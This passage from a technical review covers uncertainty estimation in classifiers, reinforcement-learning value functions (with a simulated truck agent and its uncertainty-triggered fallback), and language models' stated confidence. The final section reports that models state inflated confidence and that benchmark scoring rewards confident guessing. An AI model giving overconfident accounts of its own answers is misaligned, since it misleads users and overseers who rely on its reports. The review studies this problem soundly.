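The evidential network in the 2026 benchmark has a version of this problem. Its output $\nu$ divides the total variance $T$ into noise, $T\nu/(1+\nu)$, and ignorance, $T/(1+\nu)$. The two parts are equal when $\nu=1$, and noise makes up 90% of the total when $\nu=9$. For any value of $\nu$, the network can adjust its other outputs to keep its prediction for the next outcome exactly the same, so the data cannot determine the split. Another loss term, meant to discourage overconfidence, lowers $\nu$ where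 outcomes are noisy, so some of the noise is counted as ignorance.

Repeated outcomes for the same input would help separate ignorance from noise. Two tosses of a fair coin differ half the time, while two tosses of the trick coin never do. But most training sets have only one label per input.

### Correct estimates can miss unfamiliar inputs

Many studies test epistemic uncertainty by checking whether it rises on out-of-distribution inputs. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier's uncertainty is about which known label fits best, while a detector has to decide whether the input comes from a different source. A network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog" if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish dogs from cats. They argue that Bayesian methods, ensembles and larger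 models do not remove this mismatch.

In one demonstration by Li and colleagues, a network learned to recognize aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then received pictures of dogs. A detector based on distance between features scored 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs because it did not need them to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks. Li and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real detector has. Even this classifier could not fully separate the two groups on the harder image sets.

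Ignorance and unfamiliarity can each occur without the other. Someone who knows the law of gravity can justifiably be confident when predicting a fall from a height that nobody has tried. A model may have good reason to be uncertain about a rare breed of dog even if the breed belongs to the training distribution.

In a direct test in the 2026 benchmark, Wizgall and colleagues trained the methods on white wines and used their epistemic uncertainty estimates to pick out red ones. This was easy at first. The pair of Gaussian processes scored 0.979 and the deep ensemble 0.968, but distance from the training data alone scored 0.982. They then selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data and differed mainly in their combinations of features, such as low sulphur dioxide with high acidity. On these wines the deep ensemble scored highest, at 0.666, and the pair of Gaussian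 processes fell to 0.534.

The true posterior spread, which can be calculated exactly when the outcomes come from a Gaussian process, scored only 0.643 on the matched wines. A classifier trained on labelled red and white wines reached 0.954, so the wines were easy to tell apart, but even an exact measure of ignorance did not separate them well. The ensemble detected red wine about as well as the true spread did, although it had estimated ignorance much less accurately among the white wines. This result comes from a single pair of datasets, with about 134 wines of each colour after matching, so it illustrates the argument but does not show how common the problem is.

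Separating ignorance from noise can still help detect unfamiliar inputs. Wizgall and colleagues tested a Laplace method with the same limits on its layers as SNGP, and its score on the easy version of the test fell from 0.982 to 0.735 when they added the noise estimate to the epistemic estimate. A detector that uses total uncertainty may also flag familiar inputs that are noisy, which would make it much less useful.

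### Evidence for a separation claim

A developer who claims that a method separates ignorance from noise has to state which definition of ignorance the claim uses, because the same prediction can have an epistemic uncertainty of 25, 0.25 or 0 depending on the definition. If the claim covers only the spread of the model's posterior, the safety case needs a separate argument that the model is flexible enough for the task.

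The developer can then repeat the 2026 procedure with the product's own inputs, generating outcomes from several priors, including some that differ from the model's assumptions. Both figures should be compared with the true values in both size and rank. Results from public datasets are a poor substitute, because Mucsányi and colleagues found that the ranking of methods changed substantially between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet on nine of thirteen tasks.

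Simulations cannot show that the real task resembles any of the chosen priors, so the claim also needs experiments on real data. For the sign reader, engineers could remove most photographs of one kind of sign from the training set. The epistemic figure for that sign should rise, then fall again when they put the photographs back, while the aleatoric figure stays about the same. Blurring the photographs of another sign, in both training and testing, should mainly raise the aleatoric figure. The epistemic figure may also rise a little, because the model learns less from blurred examples, and the simulations show how much of a rise to expect.

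Repeated labels for the same input provide a check that does not depend on the model. If twenty people agree on what a photograph shows but the model's aleatoric figure is high, that figure probably includes error from the model's own limitations. The same mistake occurs when a straight line is fitted to a curve and the misfit is counted as noise. Good calibration or ranking results would not reveal this defeater.

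The most practical test of the separation is to collect new training examples where estimated epistemic uncertainty is high and see whether errors fall faster than with the same number of random examples. Ensembles have failed a version of this test on one dataset.

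## Value estimates in reinforcement learning and a driving agent that acts on their uncertainty

An agent that drives a truck predicts how well the rest of the trip will go if it brakes now, or if it doesn't. This prediction takes longer to check than a classifier's answer, which engineers can compare with a label. The right answer also depends on what the agent does later.

### From rewards to a Q-value

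Reinforcement learning treats a task as a series of steps. At each step the agent is in a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a numerical reward $r$ and moves to a new state $s'$. For a truck, the state might be the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and an action might be braking. A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. If $\gamma=0.95$, a reward of 10 received after 20 steps adds about 3.6 to the return.

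The Q-value is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy from then on:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots \mid s,a,\pi\bigr].$$

Q-learning estimates these values for the best policy, one step of experience at a time. After each step it applies the temporal-difference update

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\eta\Bigl[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\Bigr],$$

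where $\eta$ is a small step size. The sum $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$ is the target. Suppose the current estimate is 4, the reward is 0, the best estimate in the next state is 6 and $\eta=0.1$. The target is then $0.95\times6=5.7$, and the estimate moves from 4 to 4.17. A deep Q-network (DQN) does the same with a neural network in place of a table of values.

A Q-value estimates an action's expected return but does not show how uncertain that return is. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for crossing an intersection and −10 for a collision. Waiting gives a return of 8 every time, while driving on gives 10 in nine cases out of ten and −10 in the tenth. Both actions have a Q-value of 8. The network may also output 8 for an action that the agent has never tried in any similar state.

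### The highest estimate is usually too high

Q-learning also has a built-in upward bias. Its target uses the highest estimate in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates tends to have a positive error. Suppose all ten actions in a state have a true value of 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten is on average 1.54 too high.

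The highest estimate can be too high even if the errors aren't independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if the errors of $m$ equally good actions sum to zero and have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate is at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$ too high, which is 0.33 for ten actions and $C=1$. The bias then spreads, because each target contains another estimate. If the bias adds 0.1 to every target and $\gamma=0.95$, the values settle at $0.1/(1-0.95)=2$ above the true values.

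Double Q-learning answers this with two sets of estimates, trained on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value, so the target becomes

$$r+\gamma\,Q_2\bigl(s',\arg\max_{a'}Q_1(s',a')\bigr).$$

In the example with ten actions, the action selected using $Q_1$ is still the one with the most positive error in $Q_1$. But the error of $Q_2$ for that action is independent of the selection and averages zero, so the bias disappears.

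Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the bias on Atari video games by comparing DQN's value estimates with the returns the trained agent then collected. The estimates were too high in all 49 games. In two of them, Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell as the estimates rose sharply. Their remedy, Double DQN, uses an older copy of the network as the second set of estimates. It brought the values much closer to the real returns and raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human player's, on a scale where random play scores zero. But overestimation is not always harmful. DQN played Pong perfectly with slightly inflated values, and if all actions in a state are overvalued by the same amount, the best one still has the highest estimate.

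An older copy of a network makes many of the same errors as the current one. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) found that Double DQN still overestimated in every game tested except Montezuma's Revenge. The paper's method trains two sets of estimates, each with targets from the other, and it reduced overestimation in 42 of 57 games. When each set had its own network, the values were often too low. An assessor who knows only that a product uses "double" learning therefore can't tell whether its value estimates are too high or too low.

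### Two kinds of doubt about a return

An agent can learn the whole distribution of the return instead of only its mean. Let $Z_\tau(s,a)$ be the quantile at level $\tau$, the value that the return stays below with probability $\tau$. For the truck that drives on, $Z_\tau$ is −10 for every $\tau$ below 0.1 and 10 for every $\tau$ above 0.1. The network takes $\tau$ as an extra input and estimates $Z_\tau(s,a)$. During training, each target above the network's output pushes the output up with weight $\tau$, and each target below pushes it down with weight $1-\tau$. These pushes balance when a fraction $\tau$ of the targets lies below the output.

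The spread of this distribution is aleatoric uncertainty. *Stochastic Actor-Critic* (2026) traces it to random rewards, random transitions between states and the random choices of the policy itself. An agent can reduce the spread by changing its policy. For example, a truck that slows down before a blind corner faces a narrower range of outcomes than one that doesn't.

For epistemic uncertainty, researchers train an ensemble of Q-networks and measure how far their values differ, much as with classifiers. Osband and colleagues added a useful ingredient in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Each member $k$ outputs the sum of two networks,

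$$Q_k(s,a)=f_k(s,a)+\beta\,p_k(s,a),$$

where training adjusts $f_k$ but leaves $p_k$ at its random starting weights, and $\beta$ sets the scale. Where there is data, $f_k$ learns to cancel $p_k$. Elsewhere nothing forces it to, so the random functions should keep the members apart.

The uncertainty in a value estimate depends on the policy's later steps as well as the current state. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede et al., 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states and data from an agent that always took action "a". If a policy takes "a" twice and then the untried action "b", its value at the first state is uncertain even though the data fully cover that state and action, because the policy leads to a step that nobody has observed. A detector of unfamiliar inputs would raise no alarm until the third state. An ensemble of value functions can reflect the uncertainty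 at the first state, because each member's training targets include its own estimates of later states. The paper adds that ensembles trained on fixed labels are much better understood in theory than ensembles trained on targets that change during training.

### A truck at a blind intersection

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (Hoel, Wolff and Laine, 2021) combines return distributions with an ensemble and uses the result to decide when the agent driving a simulated truck should no longer be trusted. The 12-metre truck starts 200 metres from an intersection where it has to give way, and buildings or other obstacles hide part of the crossing road. Every second the agent chooses between "stop", "cruise" and "go". It receives a reward of 10 for getting across, −10 for a collision, −10 for coming too close to another vehicle and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.95. The other cars ignore the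 truck, which produces more collisions and makes the agents easier to compare.

The ensemble has ten members, each with a random prior and its own return distribution. Every new experience enters each member's memory with probability one half, so the members learn from different data. On each training trip, the truck follows one randomly chosen member, which leads it to try actions that only some members value highly. After three million training steps, Hoel and colleagues tested the agent on 1,000 new trips. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

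In use, the truck takes the action with the highest average value, provided that

$$\mathrm{Var}_\tau\bigl[\mathbb{E}_k Z_{k,\tau}\bigr]<\sigma_a^2\quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{Var}_k\bigl[\mathbb{E}_\tau Z_{k,\tau}\bigr]<\sigma_e^2.$$

The first quantity is the spread of the return distribution averaged over the members, and the second is how much their mean values differ. If either is too large, a fallback stops the truck before the intersection. If the truck can no longer stop in time, it follows the agent's choice. With braking limited to 3 metres per second squared, a truck at 15 metres per second needs about 37 metres to stop, so an alarm raised closer to the intersection than that has no effect.

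Results from light traffic show that a good estimate of risk does not make an agent careful. An agent that maximized the average return drove through at full speed and collided on 10.8% of trips, almost the same as a plain DQN. Its return distribution included the danger as negative returns at the lowest quantiles, but better outcomes outweighed them in the average. Hoel and colleagues then trained an agent to maximize the mean of the worst half of outcomes. For the gamble between 10 and −10, that mean is 6, while the mean of all outcomes is 8. This agent slowed down at the blind spot and collided on 0.1% of trips, but the average crossing time rose from 15.8 to 24.0 seconds.

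Dense traffic allowed a comparison of the full method with its parts.

| Agent | Fallback triggers when | Collisions | Crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain DQN | never | 4.0% | 31.7 s |
| One network with a return distribution | never | 1.7% | 33.0 s |
| Ensemble with random priors | never | 1.5% | 38.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | never | 0.9% | 32.0 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | $\sigma_a$ reaches 1.5 | 0.3% | 47.2 s |
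| Ensemble Quantile Network | $\sigma_a$ reaches 1.0 | 0.0% | 71.1 s |
| Ensemble Quantile Network | $\sigma_a$ reaches 1.5 or $\sigma_e$ reaches 1.0 | 0.0% | 48.9 s |

In the last row, adding the epistemic threshold removed the remaining collisions and lengthened trips by less than two seconds, whereas tightening the aleatoric threshold removed them but added 24 seconds. Some dangerous situations are so rare in training that the members still disagree about them, which is how Hoel and colleagues explain a similar result for the plain ensemble. However, a rate of 0.3% is only about three collisions in 1,000 trips, and an agent with no collisions in 1,000 trips could still have a true rate of up to 0.3% at 95% confidence. Thresholds chosen from this table also need to be tested on new trips.

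The thresholds are in units of reward, which makes them hard to read as probabilities. If the only possible returns were 10 and −10, a collision probability $p$ would give a standard deviation of $20\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and a threshold of 1.5 would trigger at a probability of about 0.6%. But harmless variation also raises the standard deviation. Crossing after five seconds is worth 7.7 and after ten seconds 6.0, so a truck that is equally likely to do either has a standard deviation of 0.9 with no danger. This may partly explain why the strictest threshold makes the truck so slow. Multiplying every reward by ten would multiply both standard deviations by ten, so engineers who adjust the reward have to set the thresholds again.

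The epistemic figure also misses some disagreements, because it compares only the members' means. Suppose one member predicts a return of either 0 or 10 with equal probability and another predicts exactly 5. They disagree about the risk, but both means are 5, so the epistemic figure is zero. A formula in *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay* (2025) compares the members quantile by quantile and then averages, which here gives an epistemic variance of 6.25 and an aleatoric variance of 6.25. This version looks preferable for a safety monitor, because disagreement about the worst outcomes should trigger the fallback.

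### Cars faster than any in training

To test unfamiliar conditions, Hoel and colleagues raised the top speed of the crossing cars in steps from 15 metres per second, the training limit, to 25. The truck started close to the intersection with a clear view, so hidden cars could not add noise. Without an epistemic threshold, collisions rose sharply with speed. With a strict threshold, the ensemble with random priors had almost no collisions, and the full method's collisions did not increase. In one case, when a car approached at 23 metres per second, the truck without a threshold pulled out and was hit, while the truck with one waited.

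However, more trips ended with the truck still waiting when time ran out. Waiting is acceptable at a quiet intersection but less so on a railway crossing, where the fallback itself would need a safety argument.

Tests in familiar traffic would not have shown whether the monitor worked. Removing the random priors or using only three members had modest effects on performance there, but the alarm for fast cars depended on having enough of both. A safety case for such an agent therefore needs tests outside the training conditions for every new version, even if the collision rate in familiar traffic has not changed.

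The estimates also don't match the truck that uses them, because the return distribution describes an agent that always follows its own choices, while the monitored truck sometimes stops instead. Hoel and colleagues raise a closely related objection to earlier work, in which other researchers trained an agent to maximize the average return and made it cautious only afterwards. In their two-step counterexample, the best cautious plan is to continue and then take a sure return of 1. An agent that judges the first step by the risks of a bolder plan gives up immediately and gets 0. Their own fallback can have the same effect, because an alarm may respond to a danger that a later stop would have avoided.

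### Confident in the gaps

Driving faster than anyone in the training data is a test outside the data's range. Gaps within that range are a different problem, as Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026) found in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, an ETH Zürich study. They studied exploration, in which an agent seeks out unfamiliar states to learn, but this requires the same estimate of epistemic uncertainty as a monitor that avoids those states.

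Diaz-Bone and colleagues first trained ensembles on a simple curve with three clusters of data points. Both a plain ensemble and one with ordinary random priors became confident between the clusters, where their predictions were wrong. In the second case, this happened because a small random network of the usual kind is almost a straight line over such a range, so a correction that cancels it at the clusters also cancels it in between. They then replaced these priors with sums of random cosine waves. With a suitable length scale, which sets how quickly the waves vary, the ensemble was uncertain between the clusters.

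They then took eight standard datasets, sorted each by one input and removed the middle third from training. The detection score below is the area under the ROC curve for distinguishing familiar points from badly predicted points in the removed third. The correlation is between the predicted standard deviation and the size of the error.

| Method | Detection score | Correlation with error |
|---|---|---|
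| Plain ensemble on resampled data | 0.734 | 0.304 |
| Ensemble with ordinary random priors | 0.749 | 0.177 |
| Ensemble with wave priors, length scale 0.5 | 0.802 | 0.191 |
| Ensemble with wave priors, length scale 0.25 | 0.844 | 0.176 |

The best detector was the worst at predicting the size of errors. The plain ensemble was the worst detector and the best at predicting error size, though its correlation of 0.304 is still weak. This agrees with Mucsányi and colleagues' conclusion that different tasks need different scores.

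These datasets have fixed labels. With value estimates, the prior causes another problem, which becomes visible when one inserts $Q=f+g$ into the temporal-difference error, with $g$ for the fixed prior and $a'$ for the next action:

$$\underbrace{r+\gamma g(s',a')-g(s,a)}_{\text{reward that }f\text{ learns from}}+\gamma f(s',a')-f(s,a).$$

The trainable part $f$ learns from a reward that includes a random term. If the real reward is 0 and the prior is 2 in the current state and −1 in the next, $f$ receives a reward of $-0.95-2=-2.95$. Later updates spread this noise to other states. A larger prior makes the noise worse, but the monitor needs a prior large enough to keep the members' estimates different. Hoel and colleagues multiply their prior by 300 and warn that too large a factor makes it hard for the trainable network to adapt.

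Diaz-Bone and colleagues remove the leak by training separate networks to predict the reward, cancel the prior and carry the remaining uncertainty back from later states. They tested this on a simulated pole-balancing task, holding the policy fixed so that they could compare each estimated value with the average return of 16 runs. Under standard training, uncertainty was about as high in states the policy visited often as in states it hardly ever reached. With separate training, uncertainty fell in the frequent states, stayed high in the rare ones and tracked the value errors better. On a simulated running robot, both measures improved only when the length scale was 2.5 or more.

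The main reservation is that the method requires choosing a length scale. The best setting for exploration was 1 in a maze and 7.5 for the running robot, and Diaz-Bone and colleagues found each by trying several. That is practical for exploration, but a safety engineer would need examples of the unfamiliar situations in advance to do the same. The method also has no theoretical guarantee. The finding about gaps is easier to apply to the driving agent. Hoel and colleagues used ordinary random priors and tested only speeds above the training range, so they did not test whether a truck trained in light and heavy traffic would become unjustifiably confident in moderate traffic.

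### Pessimism when nobody can experiment

An agent that explores adds its epistemic uncertainty to the estimated value of an action, whereas in offline reinforcement learning engineers subtract it. An offline agent learns from fixed data, such as hospital treatment records or factory logs, and cannot test actions itself. This makes overestimation especially dangerous, because the agent prefers actions with inflated values and never observes the poor results that would correct them.

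*UNIQ* (2026) uses a typical pessimistic target,

$$r+\gamma\bigl[\bar V(s')-\kappa\,\sigma(s')\bigr],$$

where $\bar V$ is the ensemble's average estimate for the next state, $\sigma$ the members' disagreement and $\kappa$ the degree of caution. Another common choice is the lowest value that any member gives. *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this has roughly the same effect as subtracting a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. For ten members with normally distributed values the multiple is 1.54, the number from the overestimation example with its sign reversed.

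Researchers call such a value a lower confidence bound. The name comes from slot-machine problems, where statisticians can derive how much to subtract using the number of times each machine has been tried. They have no such derivation for disagreement between networks. If ten networks' estimates average 6 with a standard deviation of 0.5, subtracting two standard deviations gives 5, but the true value could still be 2.

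Ensemble members can also share errors, as sign readers trained on the same wrong labels do. According to *Why So Pessimistic?* (2022), most methods train all members towards the same pessimistic target, so an error in that target affects every member.

Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, consider operators who decide each period whether to replace an ageing machine. If the operators are cautious and always replace it early, the record contains almost nothing about old machines, however many years it covers. Chenreddy and Delage also object that the lowest value in an ensemble often mixes noise with ignorance, and that taking the minimum separately for each action ignores how the errors in different actions' values are related. They instead propose a set of plausible values for all actions together, from which the agent assumes the worst case.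 One version is an ellipsoid that covers a chosen share of the model's own distribution of values.

An ellipsoid that contains 90% of the values sampled from a model need not contain the true value 90% of the time, so that share is not coverage in the sense of a safety case. Chenreddy and Delage acknowledge that, without additional regularization, their training objective allows the distribution to shrink to a single point. Evidential classifiers have the same weakness.

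Even a valid lower bound would apply only to the average return. The truck whose return is either 10 or −10 has an expected return of 8, and a guarantee that its expected return is at least 7.9 can hold even if it collides on one trip in ten. A claim about individual trips has to be based on the return distribution or on a direct count of collisions.

### When a value counts as calibrated

Calibration compares predictions with outcomes. For a value estimate, the outcome is the return, which may take hundreds of steps to observe and depends on the policy being followed. If engineers change the policy or add a fallback, the same state has a different true value, and earlier calibration measurements no longer apply.

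In a simulator one can hold the policy fixed, run it many times from the same states and compare average returns with predictions, as van Hasselt and colleagues did with complete games. With real patients or trucks this is slow, and for a policy that nobody has used yet it is impossible. Van der Laan and Kallus (2025), in *Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore propose a check that needs only single steps. A value function $v$ is Bellman calibrated if

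$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[R+\gamma v(S')\mid v(S)\bigr].$$

Among all states with a predicted value of 5, the next reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state should average 5. The data can come from a different policy, as long as that policy sometimes takes the actions the new policy would take and the analysts can correct for the difference between the two.

Van der Laan and Kallus call this a minimal requirement, and it has the same weakness as ordinary calibration. If half of the states with a prediction of 5 lead immediately to a final reward of 10 and the other half to 0, the condition holds even though every prediction is wrong by 5. Recalibrating the output cannot help, because the model gives both kinds of state the same prediction.

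Small errors in single steps can also become large over a long horizon. Van der Laan and Kallus prove that the error in the values is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{C}}{1-\gamma}\times\bigl(\text{calibration error}+\text{error of the best recalibrated model}\bigr),$$

where $C$ is 1 if the policy keeps visiting the same mix of states as the data, and grows as it drifts away from them. With the truck's discount of 0.95, the factor in front is at least 20. A calibration error of 0.1 per step, which sounds harmless, then allows the values to be wrong by 2, on a scale where a successful crossing is worth 10. A safety case that cites Bellman calibration should therefore state the discount and show that the policy stays close to the data.

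### Harms that earn no penalty

The uncertainty estimates described so far concern the return, which depends on a reward that engineers write. Even a perfect prediction of the return contains no information about harms they left out. In Hoel and colleagues' simulation, the reward includes no penalty for braking so hard that the truck's load shifts, or for leaving a queue of drivers behind it. All ten ensemble members learn from this reward, so none of their value estimates account for these harms. With more training, the members agree more closely and the estimated epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero, but the omitted harms remain as likely as before.

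The same is true of harms that the reward penalizes by the wrong amount. Discounted to the start of the trip, crossing after 16 seconds is worth $10\times0.95^{16}=4.4$, and crossing after 24 seconds is worth 2.9. An agent that crosses in 16 seconds but collides on 11% of trips can expect roughly $0.89\times4.4-0.11\times4.4=3.4$, which is more than the careful agent gets by crossing in 24 seconds. This reward favors the policy that collided on 10.8% of trips in light traffic, so that collision rate was not a failure of learning or uncertainty estimation.

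The penalty for near misses is even stranger. Taken literally, the rules subtract 10 for every second the agent spends too close to another vehicle, while a collision subtracts 10 once and ends the trip. Two seconds of near miss followed by a successful crossing are worth $-10-9.5+9.0=-10.5$, slightly worse than the $-10$ for an immediate crash.

Hoel and colleagues prefer to control risk through the return distribution rather than take the obvious step of raising the penalty for collisions. They warn that rewards of very different sizes can disrupt training, and that the parts of a complicated reward are difficult to balance. Their approach helps with harms that the reward penalizes, since a cautious agent gives more weight to bad outcomes, but not with harms that the reward omits. For those, a safety case needs separate evidence that starts from a list of hazards instead of the reward and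 includes a count of how often each hazard occurs. Another option is a monitor that detects hazards directly, and Fraunhofer researchers have published a safety argument, based on a runtime monitor, for a gridworld agent.

### What an assessor could accept

The evidence is strongest for detection, in the narrow form that Hoel and colleagues tested. When crossing cars exceed the training speeds, disagreement rises early enough for the truck to wait. To extend the claim to gaps inside the training range, developers would have to leave a middle band of speeds or traffic densities out of training and test there, because ordinary random priors failed in such gaps.

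The results in familiar traffic give some support to ranking decisions by uncertainty, since collisions fell as stricter thresholds handed more decisions to the fallback. Some of this drop would occur with any alarm, because a truck that stops more often collides less. A control that triggers the fallback equally often but at random would show how much the uncertainty estimate contributes. The epistemic threshold adds less than two seconds per trip, which suggests that it triggers the fallback mostly when it is useful.

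Developers can make a calibration claim about a fixed policy, including its fallback, in a simulator where they can compare predicted and actual returns. Using value learning does not by itself justify the claim, because it overestimated returns in nearly every game where researchers checked it.

The driving agent reports separate figures for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but no experiment tested that separation by varying noise and experience independently. The test with fast cars deliberately removed the hidden traffic, so it shows how the epistemic figure behaves without noise, but not whether the two figures remain distinct when a fast car comes out from behind a building.

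Nothing here supports a coverage claim. Training uses a pessimistic value to make an agent more careful. To present that value as a lower bound, developers would have to count how often the final policy's true average return falls below it.

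## Asking a language model how confident it is

Engineers train a classifier to output probabilities and a driving agent to output Q-values. A chatbot instead generates a confidence level such as "90%" as text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. That percentage may not match the probabilities the model uses to choose its tokens, or how often it would give the same answer if asked repeatedly.

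### One question and three numbers

Suppose someone asks a model which city was the capital of Kazakhstan in 1995. The right answer is Almaty, also known by its older name, Alma-Ata. The capital moved in 1997 to the city now called Astana. Suppose the model answers "Almaty" with a probability of 0.40, "Alma-Ata" with 0.25, "It was Almaty" with 0.15 and "Astana" with 0.20.

The 0.40 comes from token probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, get the probability of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ by multiplying the probabilities that the model gives to the answer's $T$ tokens in turn:

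$$p(y\mid x)=p(y_1\mid x)\times p(y_2\mid x,y_1)\times\cdots\times p(y_T\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{T-1}).$$

If the model generates "Al" with probability 0.65 and then "maty" with probability 0.62, the probability of that exact wording is the product, 0.40. Longer answers have smaller products, so researchers often take the $T$-th root, where $T$ is the number of tokens, to compare answers of different lengths. The root here is 0.63, which is not the probability of any event.

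To measure agreement, one asks the same question many times and compares the answers. Three of the four wordings name the same city, so 80% of the answers agree in meaning. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023, first groups the answers by meaning and then applies the entropy formula to the groups:

$$H_{\text{sem}}=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\log_2 p(c\mid x),$$

where $p(c\mid x)$ is the combined probability of all wordings with meaning $c$. The four wordings have an entropy of 1.90 bits and the two meanings only 0.72, because most of the variation was in the phrasing.

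A model that always answers "Astana" has a semantic entropy of zero, whether or not the answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions from Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, and the most common answer was wrong for 893 of the questions. Agreement between different companies' models is not independent confirmation either. Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* and found that they tended to fail on the same questions, with an average correlation of 0.43, or 0.21 under revised grading.

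Verbalized confidence is the number a model generates when someone asks how sure it is. It should be the probability that the answer the model just gave is correct. Someone who knows the facts would put that probability at 100% after "Almaty" and 0% after "Astana". If the request comes before the answer, the number refers to a different event. *Position* (2026), a paper on making models' descriptions of themselves match their behaviour, treats a percentage given in advance as an estimate of how often the model would get the question right, which is 80% in the example.

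| Signal | Event it refers to | Value in the example | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The model generates this wording | 0.40 | Access to the model's probabilities |
| Agreement | The model gives an answer with this meaning | 0.80 | Many samples and a way to group them |
| Verbalized confidence | This answer is correct | Whatever the model outputs, such as 95% | One more question |

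A model can be well calibrated on one signal and badly calibrated on another, so anyone reporting a calibration figure needs to name the signal. Many companies don't give customers token probabilities, and repeated sampling multiplies the cost. Teams that build on someone else's model therefore often use verbalized confidence, which is also the signal users see.

### Calibration before and after post-training

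*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) is the standard reference for the finding that token probabilities are well calibrated on multiple-choice and yes/no questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 later reported worse calibration after post-training, the stage in which developers use human ratings to turn a text predictor into an assistant. According to Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, post-training harms calibration even when it improves accuracy.

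Scoring rules may be part of the reason models guess confidently. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 20% chance of being right therefore earns 0.2 points on average, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

Tian and colleagues (2023) asked post-trained models to state their confidence as a percentage and found that these percentages could be better calibrated than the models' token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) tried many ways of asking and found that models remained miscalibrated, mostly overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite a 2026 experiment in which models were significantly more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own output than when the user had supplied it.

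### Figures for the models of 2026

Later model reports have not followed the GPT-4 report in publishing calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports and model cards for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and six families of open models, and found dozens of benchmark scores but nothing on calibration. They describe their review as an illustration, not a complete survey. The available numbers therefore come mostly from outside researchers, who each used a different task and prompt.

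Sánchez, who works at Toryx, gave models a folder of invented financial documents and 41 questions, such as whether a fund's rules allow it to buy more of a security. Each reply had to contain an answer, a confidence from 0 to 100 and a list of the files used. In one condition the folder held only the relevant documents, and in another it also held many irrelevant ones. Each model answered every question three times. A separate quiz tested how well the models read charts. The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, excluding the few answers that came without a confidence figure. The averages for the document questions are calculated from Sánchez's grouped results.

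| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol, stated / correct | Claude Fable 5, stated / correct |
|---|---|---|
| Charts | 97.9% / 97.1% | 89.3% / 97.1% |
| Relevant documents only | 98.5% / 82.9% | 91.8% / 89.4% |
| Full folder | 97.7% / 78.9% | 88.2% / 80.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence stayed at about 98% across tests. That happened to match its accuracy on the charts, which were easy, so it looks almost perfectly calibrated on the charts alone. Fable 5's confidence did fall by less than four points when the evidence was harder to find, but its accuracy fell by nine. With confidence sorted into four bins, the ECE on the document questions rose from about 0.05 to 0.10 for Fable 5 and from 0.16 to 0.19 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 97.8% confidence on the charts and got 84.3% right.

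The sizes of these gaps are uncertain because there were only 41 questions and the automatic grader rejected some correct answers over the format of a date or amount. Across all six models, 72% of the answers marked wrong in the full-folder condition had a stated confidence of at least 80. Under provisional regrading, the share was about half.

Claude models did well on a different task, labelling texts for social scientists. *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) tested 19 language models, which gave a label and a confidence in the same reply. The median ECE across tasks was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Sonnet 5, and above 0.157 for each of the other sixteen. However, a model's ECE on a single task can be much higher than its median. A specialized labelling model in the same study had a median ECE of 0.157 but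 an ECE of 0.538 on judging empathy.

Low calibration error can also be uninformative. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) asked models to prove 398 research-level statements in theoretical computer science and to state their confidence before an external verifier checked the proofs. It measured root-mean-square calibration error, which gives large gaps between confidence and accuracy more weight than the ECE does. Claude Opus 4.8 had an error of about 2%, but the verifier accepted only about 2% of its proofs, so stating low confidence in every proof would produce that result. The error of GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.7%, 4.3% and 10.8% at three increasing levels of reasoning effort. A calibration figure therefore applies to a model at a particular setting.

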